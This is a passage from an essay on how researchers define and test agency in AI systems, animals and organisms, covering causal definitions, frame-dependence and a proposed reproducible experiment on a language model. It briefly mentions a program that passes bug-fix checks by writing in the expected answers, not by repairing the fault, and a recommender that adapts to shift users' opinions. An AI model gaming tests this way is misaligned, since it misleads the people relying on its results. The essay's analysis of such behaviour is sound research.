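The table assumes that the language model is capable enough to work out from its failures that the ice has changed. The first program isn't an agent by itself. The second looks like one to an investigator who only moves the cheese, but its rule never changes. On the reversed ice it gets the cheese only 25 per cent of the time, when 75 per cent is possible. It fails in the same way as Hershberger's chicks, which chased a cup that moved away from them. The program would also keep turning towards the cheese if the experimenter placed the mouse at random, so its response does not depend on the effect of its choice.

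The verdict on the language model depends on what the modeller counts as the model's policy. If the policy is the complete rule for turning everything the model has read into its next move, the weights fix it, so it never changes. The modeller could instead define the policy as how the model chooses on the fiftieth trial, after reading about the first forty-nine, and that does depend on how slippery the ice is.

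In Kenton and colleagues' example of a program that plays a gambling machine, the policy in round two depends on what the program won in round one, which supports the second reading. By the same reasoning, a language model with fixed weights can be an agent over a long conversation, even if it is not one over a single move. The modeller faces the same choice with the mouse that keeps a tally of its successes.

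Leventov pointed out a further difficulty with agents that can reflect. A person may change policy after a single surprising event, and other people may anticipate this. For example, a person who is picked up and put in the wrong square once may conclude that the rules have changed for every trial. The experimenter can make the trial too short for the person to adapt, but must then report its length with the result.

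*A Matter of Time* (2026) makes timescale part of the theory, treating living things as maintained by constraints that act, decay and regenerate at different speeds. In this account, an organism is goal-directed when it maintains whatever keeps it viable, and it is an agent when it also adjusts its relation to its surroundings in anticipation. The paper replaces an all-or-nothing verdict with claims that researchers can test at a stated scale.

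### Telling mechanisms from other variables

Investigators have to decide which variables are mechanisms before they can apply the definition. MacDermott and colleagues object that nothing in the definition settles this. They note that modellers can describe essentially the same mouse with or without mechanism variables, and that the procedure finds an agent only when the description includes them.

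Leventov argued that even Kenton and colleagues' own examples blur the distinction between object-level variables and mechanisms. One example is a system that recommends content to a user. Researchers had proposed rewarding such a system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks, so that it would have no reason to change those opinions. In the diagram, the user model is an object-level variable, but Leventov thought it was a mechanism because it represents how the user behaves.

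Kenton and colleagues use this example to show why mechanisms matter. If developers build the click predictor from data about past users, a change in how people react to recommended content changes the data, the predictor and eventually the recommendations. The system therefore adapts to how its recommendations influence people, which is what the proposal was supposed to prevent. If developers obtain the predictor in some other way, it may not depend on how people react. The game graph is the same in both cases, so researchers cannot tell from the graph alone whether the proposal is safe. Kenton and colleagues conclude that researchers can rely on such graphs to analyse incentives only if no mechanism except an agent's policy responds to other mechanisms.

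Everitt's point about repeated situations is probably the best reply to MacDermott and colleagues, because whatever stays constant within a trial but can differ between series of trials is a natural candidate for a mechanism. A model without mechanism variables leaves out what happens when the ice changes for a whole series. This reply doesn't work for unique events, such as a government's decision to go to war, unless someone can say what would count as repeating them.

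Leventov also objected to mechanisms that nobody can change. He argued that a mechanism is a product of the modeller's imagination if an investigator can learn about it only by watching the variable it governs. He proposed treating mechanisms as beliefs in the mouse's brain, with causal links running from what the mouse sees to what it believes. This fits the way mice learn, but the slipperiness of the ice is separate from the mouse's belief about it, since an experimenter can make the ice more slippery before the mouse has formed any belief.

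The objection is stronger for something like a person's preferences, which an experimenter may be able to observe but not set. Kenton and colleagues advise that modellers should know how to intervene on every mechanism. This would exclude such cases, so the procedure would not apply to much of human life. In the comments, Everitt defended a weaker requirement, that the experiments be possible in principle.

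The definition identifies agents by means of interventions, but it isn't circular, because investigators don't have to recognize one agent before they can find another. Someone or something has to intervene, and *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) explicitly includes an agent that decides which interventions happen, while leaving the word "agent" undefined. This agent only has to lie outside the system, so that nothing in the system affects what it does. It need not be intelligent, so a random number generator could choose when to reverse the ice.

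### Degrees of agency

The procedure draws a link if a policy changes at all. A mouse that goes right 90 per cent of the time on the original ice and 89 per cent on the reversed ice would count as responding to the ice, just like one that switches direction completely. Leventov objects that agency comes in degrees. MacDermott and colleagues make the same objection and add that a graded measure fits better with Dennett's view, on which Kenton and colleagues based their definition.

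MacDermott and colleagues' own measure has the opposite weakness. It scores a system only in the situations it encounters, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early difference leads them into different situations. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that applying the measure after interventions might help, but leave this to future work.

To apply a combined measure to the mouse, an investigator could record equally many choices on the original ice and on reversed ice, where the mouse slips three times in four, giving it time to adapt. The investigator would then find the single level of reliability in pursuing cheese that best predicts both sets of choices. A mouse that always makes the better choice scores 1 bit per choice. A clockwork mouse scores 0, because it makes the better choice on the original ice and the worse one on the reversed ice. A mouse that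 always goes right on the original ice and goes right half the time on the reversed ice scores 0.19 bits. The combined measure therefore gives a degree of adaptation and separates the first two mice, which the original measure scored equally. But the scores would change if the investigator recorded more choices on one kind of ice, so the modeller has another choice to report.

### Agents made of other agents

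In the actor-critic system, the procedure found two agents, but Kenton and colleagues also offered a simpler diagram with a single agent that pursues reward. They did not explain why both diagrams could be right. Jørgensen and colleagues explain this using causal abstraction, a way of checking whether a simple model faithfully summarizes a detailed one.

To check this, the investigator makes a change in the detailed model, works out the result and translates it into the terms of the simple model. The investigator then translates the change into the same terms, makes it in the simple model and works out the result. If the two results always agree, the simple model is a valid abstraction. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the diagram with one agent passes this check, and that the system in that diagram chooses the action with the highest expected reward. A system can therefore be two agents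 at one level of description and one agent at another without contradiction.

They also relax the assumption about rational choice by letting the modeller specify what counts as a rational response. But if the utility is the same whatever a variable does, every response is equally good, so every variable counts as an agent with respect to that utility. They therefore distinguish trivial agents from those whose behaviour changes in at least some circumstances.

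They then simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total to measure how far a group acts like a single agent. Citizens voted on how much their country should pollute, and each cared about both their country's pollution and the world total. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent with its own preferences. They compared these predictions with a baseline that ignored the changes.

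| Voting rule | Error if countries are agents | Baseline error |
|---|---|---|
| Voters pay for the effect of their vote on others | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| One random citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Treating a country as an agent works well under the first two rules but not when a random citizen decides. However, some of the error under the random rule may arise because the outcome is unpredictable. Even a single person who decided by tossing a coin would be hard to predict. The researchers also gave the countries preferences of the same mathematical form as the citizens'. They describe the simulation as a proof of concept with unrealistic assumptions.

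Another of their results is that, under certain conditions, merging variables into one supposed decision can't produce a non-trivial agent if none of the mechanisms being merged responds to anything. One condition is that the simpler model must keep all the information about the inputs to that decision. This result partly supports Kenton's prediction in the comments that merging variables will usually change the number of agents found but not whether there are any. The result doesn't rule out that merging could hide an agent.

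### How many experiments the procedure needs

Kenton suggested merging variables in response to a commenter who asked how much work the procedure would take. If every variable has two settings, the full search takes up to 480 comparisons for the mouse's six variables, about 135,000 for twelve variables, and about 100 million for twenty. Each comparison takes many trials, because the experimenter must wait for the agent to adapt and then estimate its new policy from a limited number of choices.

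A critic pointed out that the paper repeatedly mentions experiments and real systems. Everitt admitted he had gone too far in calling practical algorithms almost irrelevant, but he maintained that nobody can yet run an algorithm that lists all the agents in an environment. Researchers can also adopt the definition without the experiments. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), for example, bases its definition of "functional agency" in AI systems on Kenton and colleagues' work.

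### Four properties that depend on a frame

Kenton and colleagues describe a choice of variables as a frame for modelling a system. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend this idea to agency in general. They start from a definition by Barandiaran and others, on which an agent is an individual, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. They argue that deciding whether a system has any one of these properties requires a further choice, and they call the collection of these choices a reference frame.

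An observer who treats a system as an individual must draw a boundary around it. In an example that Abel and colleagues borrow from the physicist Niels Bohr, a stick may count as part of the person holding it or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. Similarly, the boundary of a learning program could include its whole neural network and its random number generator, or only the last few layers of the network. Abel and colleagues cite a proof by Jiang that important quantities, including the best policy, can depend on this choice.

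The source of an action can also be described in different ways. If a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, one could describe the fall as the wall's action, but the energy came from the ball and its operator. A bird flapping its wings, by contrast, seems to be the source of its own movement. Abel and colleagues think the causal definition roughly captures this distinction, but note that its verdict depends on which variables the modeller includes.

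Goals are harder still, because an observer can find a goal for anything. The observer could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. The observer needs a principle to exclude these goals, such as a preference for simple goals or Dennett's requirement that a goal should help predict behaviour.

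Whether a system is adaptive depends on which changes in behaviour count. The program that moves towards visible cheese is adaptive if any change of direction counts, but not if its rule has to change. Abel and colleagues cite Lotfi Zadeh's 1963 argument that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so the useful question is what it adapts to.

Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and say they have neither a mathematical definition of a frame nor a formal proof. Their examples show that observers have to make choices, but not that these choices are arbitrary, which is what Abel and colleagues claim. They also suggest choosing the frame that best predicts or explains behaviour, and if that principle is sound, the choice is not arbitrary.

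### Whether agency is like velocity

A passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second on a train moving at 30 metres per second. The passenger's velocity is 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Velocity depends on the frame of reference, but it isn't a matter of opinion, because once the frame is stated, anyone can measure the velocity and check the result.

The dispute over the thermostat is similar. People who say the thermostat and its designers together form an agent can agree about every experiment with people who deny that the thermostat alone is one. Both accept that an installed thermostat doesn't adapt when its heater is replaced with a cooler, and that its designers would have built it differently for a cooler. They differ only in where they draw the system's boundary. Once they specify that boundary, each verdict is objective, just as a velocity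 is once the reference frame is specified.

But a definition can be exact without being useful. In their paper on plasticity, Abel and colleagues start from a set of possible actions and a set of possible observations, and define an agent as any rule that gives the probabilities of the next action from the history so far. If we swap the two sets, every environment, including the ice, counts as an agent.

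The comparison with velocity is weakest for the choice of what counts as a goal. Suppose one investigator says thermostats have goals and another says they don't. If each investigator's principle for recognizing goals is part of a frame, both are right relative to their frames, but this only restates their disagreement. The causal definition does better because it replaces the choice of principle with an experiment that tests whether the policy responds to its effects.

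Physicists have a general rule for converting velocities from one frame of reference to another. There are only partial rules for converting verdicts about agency from one set of modelling choices to another. Kenton and colleagues explain which labels change when a modeller leaves out a decision or a utility, and Jørgensen and colleagues specify when a model with one agent faithfully summarises a model with several. Researchers can still compare different systems under the same modelling choices without a general rule. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026), for example, defines agents relative to a chosen way of describing a system and chosen periods of time, and limits its claims to comparisons in which these choices match.

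Some frames for describing agents are better than others, whereas the train and the ground are equally good frames for describing motion as long as the train moves steadily. A model that includes only the mouse's choice contains no agent. Adding the ice and the cheese produces a model that does contain one, and only this larger model can predict that the mouse will start going left when the ice reverses.

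## What the tests do for scientific communication

A judgment about whether a system is an agent helps other researchers if they can use it to predict what the system will do. Suppose a laboratory calls AlphaGo's policy network an agent because the description "it wants to win at Go" predicts its moves concisely. A reader who knows only the causal definition might expect the network to adapt if the rules changed so that the player with less territory won. But its training is over, so it would keep playing for territory. The reader would have drawn a false conclusion even though both the laboratory and the reader used the word "agent" correctly by their own tests.

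### Seven systems under four tests

The next table applies four of the proposals to seven systems. The goal-based score is Orseau and colleagues' probability that a system is an agent, and the influence measure is empowerment. The source's name follows each published verdict. The other verdicts are worked out here from the definitions.

| System | Copy test | Goal-based score | Influence measure | Causal definition |
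|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock blocking a pipe | Fails | Low, unless an irregular rock exactly fits the pipe | Zero | Not an agent: Kenton and colleagues |
| Installed thermostat | Passes only without the environment check | Borderline: Orseau and colleagues | Above zero | Not an agent by itself, but one together with the process that created it: Kenton and colleagues |
| Mail daemon | Fails: Huhns and Singh | Borderline | Above zero | Not an agent |
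| Trained policy (AlphaGo's network) | Fails if the copies play separate games | High: Orseau and colleagues | Above zero | Generally not an agent: Kenton and colleagues |
| The process that trained it | Fails if the training runs are separate | Probably high | Above zero | Agent: Kenton and colleagues |
| Rat pressing a lever for food | Probably passes | High, if the record covers varied situations | Above zero | Agent, unless pressing has become a habit |
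| Language model with tools | Passes if the copies share files and check them | High for many tasks it is given | Above zero | Depends on how long it has to adapt |

The mail daemon is an example of how to apply the tests. The rule "Put each message in the mailbox it is addressed to" is about as short as any description of a goal, so the daemon's score is borderline. The daemon has some influence, because it can deliver a message or hold it back and can check the mailbox afterwards. But it is not an agent by the causal definition, because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the mailboxes so that Ann's messages reached Bob.

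The language model's result on the copy test depends on shared files, as it did for web crawlers. A second coding assistant will move on to another bug only if it can see that the first has fixed this one.

All four tests exclude an ordinary rock and probably include a rat that has not formed a habit. The other five systems, which are the ones people argue about, get mixed results. The influence measure does little to separate them, since everything except the rock scores above zero. It can also give high scores to systems that fail other tests. AlphaGo's network can open a game on any of 361 points and see where its stone went, so it scores log₂ 361, or about 8.5 bits, for that move, compared with 0.19 bits for the mouse on the ice.

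### One concept or several

The four tests detect properties that can occur separately, so they can give different results for the same system without any of them being wrong, just as a thermometer and a barometer can. For example, a program that plays solitaire well would score highly for the goal of winning but fail the copy test, while a random switch has influence but doesn't pursue a goal.

More careful measurement would not resolve these disagreements either. With another thousand recorded games, "it wants to win at Go" would explain the network's moves even better, but the network still would not adapt to new rules.

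The properties are still related. An agent under the causal definition must have influence in some circumstances. A high goal-based score is also some evidence of adaptation, especially if the record covers situations where the same goal required different actions.

The tests offer competing definitions of "agent", and the best choice depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone who plans to run many copies of a program needs to know whether the copies will respond to one another. Someone who wants to predict a program's next move needs to know how well a goal explains its previous moves. An investigator should measure the program's influence to find out what it could do under a different controller, and use the causal definition to find out whether it will cope when its actions have different effects.

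### The dispute in AI

In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Brinnae Bent of Duke University gives a recent example of the confusion. Two papers at one prominent AI conference had "agents" in their titles, but one arranged language models in a hierarchy to make medical decisions and the other used reinforcement learning to train programs for tasks such as hide-and-seek.

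Companies also disagree about what counts as an agent. Anthropic uses the word for systems in which a language model directs its own process and tool use. LangChain, which makes software for building such systems, only requires that a language model decide an application's control flow, meaning which step comes next. Bent argues that rival benchmarks for agents rest on their makers' unstated assumptions about what an agent is, and that policymakers may adopt incomplete or outdated definitions.

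Bent would keep the word "agent" but reserve it for systems that affect their environment, pursue goals and have a persistent state. Each qualifying system is then graded threshold, intermediate or advanced on five dimensions: interaction with the environment, complexity of goals, coherence over time, learning, and autonomy. An ordinary robot vacuum cleaner qualifies. It is intermediate on coherence, because it stores maps and its cleaning history, and on autonomy, because it can work alone and return to its charger. It gets its lowest grade on learning, because it cannot improve with experience.

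Bent does not apply the scheme consistently. He excludes static expert systems, which answer questions from a fixed set of rules, partly because they do not learn. But learning is not one of the three requirements, and the vacuum cleaner does not learn either. Two careful readers could therefore disagree about an expert system that also updates a database. Bent describes the gradings as illustrative and leaves numerical measures to later research.

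Bent treats a language model with tools as an edge case. It may qualify as an agent if its tools really change something, it keeps track of the situation, and its goal-directed behaviour goes "beyond simple pattern matching". An investigator can check whether the tools made a lasting change by looking at the files afterwards. To check whether the model keeps track of the situation, they can make the same request after two different histories and compare the responses. The third condition is harder to check because it is unclear what would count as going beyond pattern matching. The causal definition offers a more precise substitute, in which the investigator changes what the tools do and sees whether the model changes how it uses them.

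*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) requires five elements: perception of the situation, lasting commitments, an appraisal of what matters now, a choice of behaviour within constraints, and feedback that revises the other elements. A system that lacks any one of these is not an agent, however capable it is. A thermostat fails because its threshold is fixed and it doesn't appraise anything. A basic robot vacuum that follows a set routine and returns to its charger at a fixed battery level would probably fail for the same reason, although Bent counts such machines as agents.

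Some of these elements are hard to observe. If a personal assistant program stays quiet when a message arrives, it may have decided to wait, or it may have found nothing to decide. Ferreira uses the program's internal record to tell these cases apart and accepts that an outsider can't do so without access to it.

An experimenter could still test for appraisal by varying the situation. In one of Ferreira's examples, an assistant notices a critical warning from a system at work and a burst of family messages about a school event. The warning should come first, unless the messages are about a child who has been injured and is on the way to hospital. The experimenter could send the same warning with each version of the messages and see whether the assistant changes which it puts first. Such a change might be enough for Ferreira, who counts an element as present because of its role in organizing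 behaviour, but it would not show that the program has a separate component for appraisal. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments.

*Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) argues that researchers should study the language-model systems people already call agents the way they study animals, by observing them, changing their circumstances and interpreting what they do. The paper does not try to decide which systems are agents. Researchers can therefore use its proposal without deciding whether a payroll program is one, a question that Maes's own definition from the 1990s left Franklin and Graesser unsure about.

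Cherep and colleagues are concerned that a success score can hide important differences. Two programs may both pass every check on a bug fix, although one repaired the fault and the other wrote in the answers that the checks expected. They say that a score *M* does not identify a property φ if two policies can have the same *M* but different φ. A behavioural test provides another measure, *B*, which differs whenever φ does. In the example of the mouse on the ice, a clockwork mouse and an adaptable one both get the cheese on 70 trials in a hundred, so *M* is the same. Their choices after the ice reverses can serve as *B*.

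Raffin and colleagues tested a real counterpart to the clockwork mouse, a simple oscillator that makes robots walk without using their sensors. It was competitive with trained controllers on the usual benchmarks, and it kept working when sensor noise made the trained controllers much worse. A system that doesn't respond to its surroundings can therefore be more reliable than one that does, so passing a test for agency is not always an advantage.

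In other work by Cherep and colleagues, a program intercepted web pages and altered the prices, ratings and nudges that shopping agents saw. The agents were far more sensitive to all of these than human shoppers were. These interventions show what influences an agent's choices. To apply the causal definition, the experimenter would also have to change their results, for example by making the "buy" button cancel the order.

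The tests can settle the factual part of this dispute, such as whether a particular language model keeps track of earlier events or adapts when its tools change, but not whether the word "agent" should require memory or lasting commitments. Bent and Ferreira could agree about everything a vacuum cleaner does and still classify it differently. Evidence could indirectly favour one definition if the systems that definition groups together also shared other important behaviour, such as failing in the same way. Neither paper reports such a comparison.

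### The dispute in biology

Biologists are having a similar argument about whether all organisms are agents. In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) criticize the view that every organism, with or without a nervous system, is capable of goal-directed, self-determining activity. They find no empirical evidence that this view could advance experimental research, and they think feedback mechanisms that evolved by natural selection explain the same phenomena better.

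Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026) summarizes their argument as the claim that talk of agency either refers to something biologists already study or invokes a vague power that explains nothing. DiFrisco told the magazine that the claim that organisms devise their own goals is untestable unless those organisms can report their mental states. Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology, raised the related worry that "agency" is often just a fancy synonym for plasticity, the ability to respond differently in different conditions.

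Philip Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, replies that DiFrisco and Gawne have made a category error. In his view, they treat agency as a rival to mechanistic explanations, when it is a phenomenon that mechanisms produce. Biologists can describe how molecules absorb light and transfer electrons, and they still use the concept of photosynthesis. Ball adds that natural selection explains why hares run from foxes but not why a particular hare turns left. He also accepts that some writers have claimed too much for agency.

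The comparison with photosynthesis is only partly convincing, because biologists have agreed methods for measuring photosynthesis but not agency. Ball also complains that anything a fox does can be attributed to adaptation, so adaptation as such predicts nothing. The same is true of agency unless researchers say in advance what the fox's goal is and what would count against that claim.

DiFrisco and Gawne, whom Ball quotes, say that goals can explain behaviour only if researchers can link them to something detectable other than the behaviour's actual outcomes. Ball calls this a good point and suggests looking at the decision-making circuits in a fox's brain.

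The devaluation experiments give a more direct answer. Pressing produced no food in Adams and Dickinson's final test, so the evidence that the rats had been pressing to get food did not depend on the outcome of their pressing, and no rat had to report its mental states. However, this shows only that the rats had a goal, not that they devised it, which is the claim DiFrisco called untestable.

Animal experiments also help with Okasha's worry. Hershberger's chicks responded flexibly to the position of the cup, so their approach to food was plastic, but most of them kept chasing the cup even though this drove it away. Adapting to the effects of one's actions is therefore a narrower property than plasticity. A biologist who shows that an organism adapts in this way shows more than that its behaviour varies with conditions.

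The causal definition could also show where the adaptation takes place. Many bacteria swim towards nutrients. Suppose an experimenter built a chamber that moved the nutrients away whenever a bacterium swam towards them, as Hershberger's motor moved the cup. If the bacterium never changed its response but its descendants evolved the opposite one over many generations, then under the causal definition the agency would belong to the lineage and the process of selection. This would fit DiFrisco and Gawne's view that natural selection produces goal-directedness. If a single bacterium learned to swim the other way, the case for calling the bacterium itself an agent would be stronger.

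Neither result would end the dispute. Ball could accept the first and still say that evolution gave the bacterium a goal, just as it gave the bacterium a shape. DiFrisco and Gawne could accept the second and say that it revealed only another feedback mechanism.

Some defenders of biological agency make claims that are easier to test. Sonia Sultan, a biologist whose work DiFrisco and Gawne criticize, told Quanta Magazine that she doesn't mean conscious desire or intention by agency. She and two colleagues define it as an organism's capacity to contribute to its own persistence and functioning by regulating itself in response to conditions. Experimenters can test for this by blocking a form of regulation and seeing whether the organism survives less well. But the tests discussed so far are for other properties, so a bacterium could fail all of them and still be an agent in Sultan's sense. Henry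 Potter, another researcher in the debate, thinks the main way to make agency a scientific concept is to develop indicators for its different dimensions.

### What to do with the word

Bent and Ferreira want to keep the word and define it more strictly. Their definitions disagree, so if researchers adopted both, the word would have more meanings than it does now. Bent accepts that nobody can force a field to change its vocabulary and hopes that researchers will adopt the scheme because it is useful. The same paper recommends, more modestly, that researchers and benchmark makers should state which dimensions they are studying and to what degree. This would help even if nobody agreed on the minimum requirements.

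Another option is to use narrower terms. A system that chooses actions for their effects could be called a "consequentialist", which fits the causal definition well and would stop people from inferring that the system is sociable or conscious. But philosophers already use the word for someone who judges the morality of actions by their results.

A narrower term needs a test just as much as "agent" does, because new words can also become ambiguous. In 1958, the biologist Colin Pittendrigh introduced "teleonomy" to separate the objective goal-directedness of organisms from the discredited idea that evolution follows a plan. According to *Goal attributions in biology*, those who adopted the term did not all define it in the same way. In computing, "softbot" and "knowbot" also became ambiguous in the 1990s.

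Scientists could also leave "agent" undefined, as biologists do with "life". In 1993, a team led by the astronomer Carl Sagan tested whether life on Earth could be detected from measurements the Galileo spacecraft had taken as it flew past three years earlier. As Quanta Magazine recounts, the team tentatively concluded that it could. The team did not need an agreed definition of life, because it could report the light and radio signals that supported its conclusion.

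This is a good model for reporting evidence, but "agent" is harder to leave informal than "alive". Most biologists study things that are clearly alive, so borderline cases such as viruses rarely affect whether others can understand their results. Papers on AI agents, however, are often about borderline cases.

Finally, researchers can study when people ascribe agency instead of asking which systems have it. In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people an animated film of geometric shapes, and viewers readily made up stories about the shapes' intentions. DiFrisco and Gawne use a version with a bacterium and a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, to suggest that people project purposes where there are none. Ball replies that viewers of the original film did detect real agency but wrongly attributed it to the shapes instead of to Heider and Simmel, who had chosen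 the movements to suggest a story.

The causal definition supports Ball on this point. A triangle in a finished film would not change its path if someone put an obstacle on the screen, but the animators would have drawn a different path if they had wanted to tell a different story. Viewers' impressions can still explain why describing something in terms of goals seems natural. In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) say that such descriptions carry risks, but can be shorter and require less computation than descriptions of the underlying algorithm, and can suggest hypotheses about how something works.

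The most practical policy is probably to let people use "agent" informally but expect them to describe the test whenever a result depends on the word. Researchers could then check one another's claims without first agreeing on a definition.

### A claim another laboratory could check

The claim "this language model is an agent" does not specify how another laboratory could check it. Researchers could replace it with one that does by running an experiment with the same structure as the mouse on the ice. In this experiment, the model has to get documents to a recipient who works in one of two offices. It chooses between tool A and tool B, and after each attempt it learns only whether the recipient received the document.

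| Item | What the laboratory reports |
|---|---|
| Test | The causal definition, applied to the choice of tool |
| Boundary | One named version of the model, with fixed weights, its instructions and the record of the current conversation; its developers and its training are outside |
| Variables | The tool chosen, the office where the document arrives, and whether the recipient gets it |
| Starting conditions | A sends documents north and B sends them south, each with probability 0.75; the recipient is in the north office with probability 0.9 |
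| Interventions | Swap the tools' effects; move the recipient; deliver documents to a random office |
| Time to adapt | 200 attempts in one conversation, of which only the last 50 count |
| Repetition | 40 new conversations for each condition; the model is never told which condition applies |

The laboratory also reports how often the model chose tool A in each condition. The last column of the next table contains invented figures to show what a positive result might look like.

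| Condition | Success with A | Success with B | Model chooses A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting conditions | 0.70 | 0.30 | 92% |
| Tools swapped | 0.30 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Recipient usually in the south office | 0.30 | 0.70 | 9% |
| Random delivery, recipient usually north | 0.50 | 0.50 | 51% |
| Random delivery, recipient usually south | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Recipient equally often in each office | 0.50 | 0.50 | 52% |
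| Recipient equally often in each office, tools swapped | 0.50 | 0.50 | 49% |
| Starting conditions, record deleted after each attempt | 0.70 | 0.30 | 61% |
| Tools swapped, record deleted after each attempt | 0.30 | 0.70 | 60% |

With these figures, the model responds when the tools change and when the recipient moves. It stops responding to the recipient's location when its choice no longer affects delivery, so the response depends on the effect of the choice. When the recipient is equally likely to be in either office, swapping the tools makes no detectable difference, so the model doesn't appear to favour one office for its own sake. The last two rows show that without the record of earlier attempts, the model does not adapt and has only a slight preference for tool A.

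The laboratory could then write: "With fixed weights and a record of its earlier attempts, this model learned within 200 attempts to choose whichever tool was more likely to get documents to the recipient. It did not learn this when we deleted the record." By the causal definition, the choice of tool is a decision and delivery to the recipient is its utility. The claim covers only this task. The full report would include the exact instructions, because telling the model to watch for faulty tools might change the result.

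A second laboratory can now repeat the experiment and either confirm the result or find a specific disagreement. If it deletes the record and the model does not adapt, its result agrees with the original claim. Had the two laboratories reported only whether the model is an agent, they might have contradicted each other. If the second laboratory keeps the record and the model still chooses tool A nine times in ten after the tools are swapped, the laboratories can compare their instructions, model versions and numbers of attempts to find out why their results differ.
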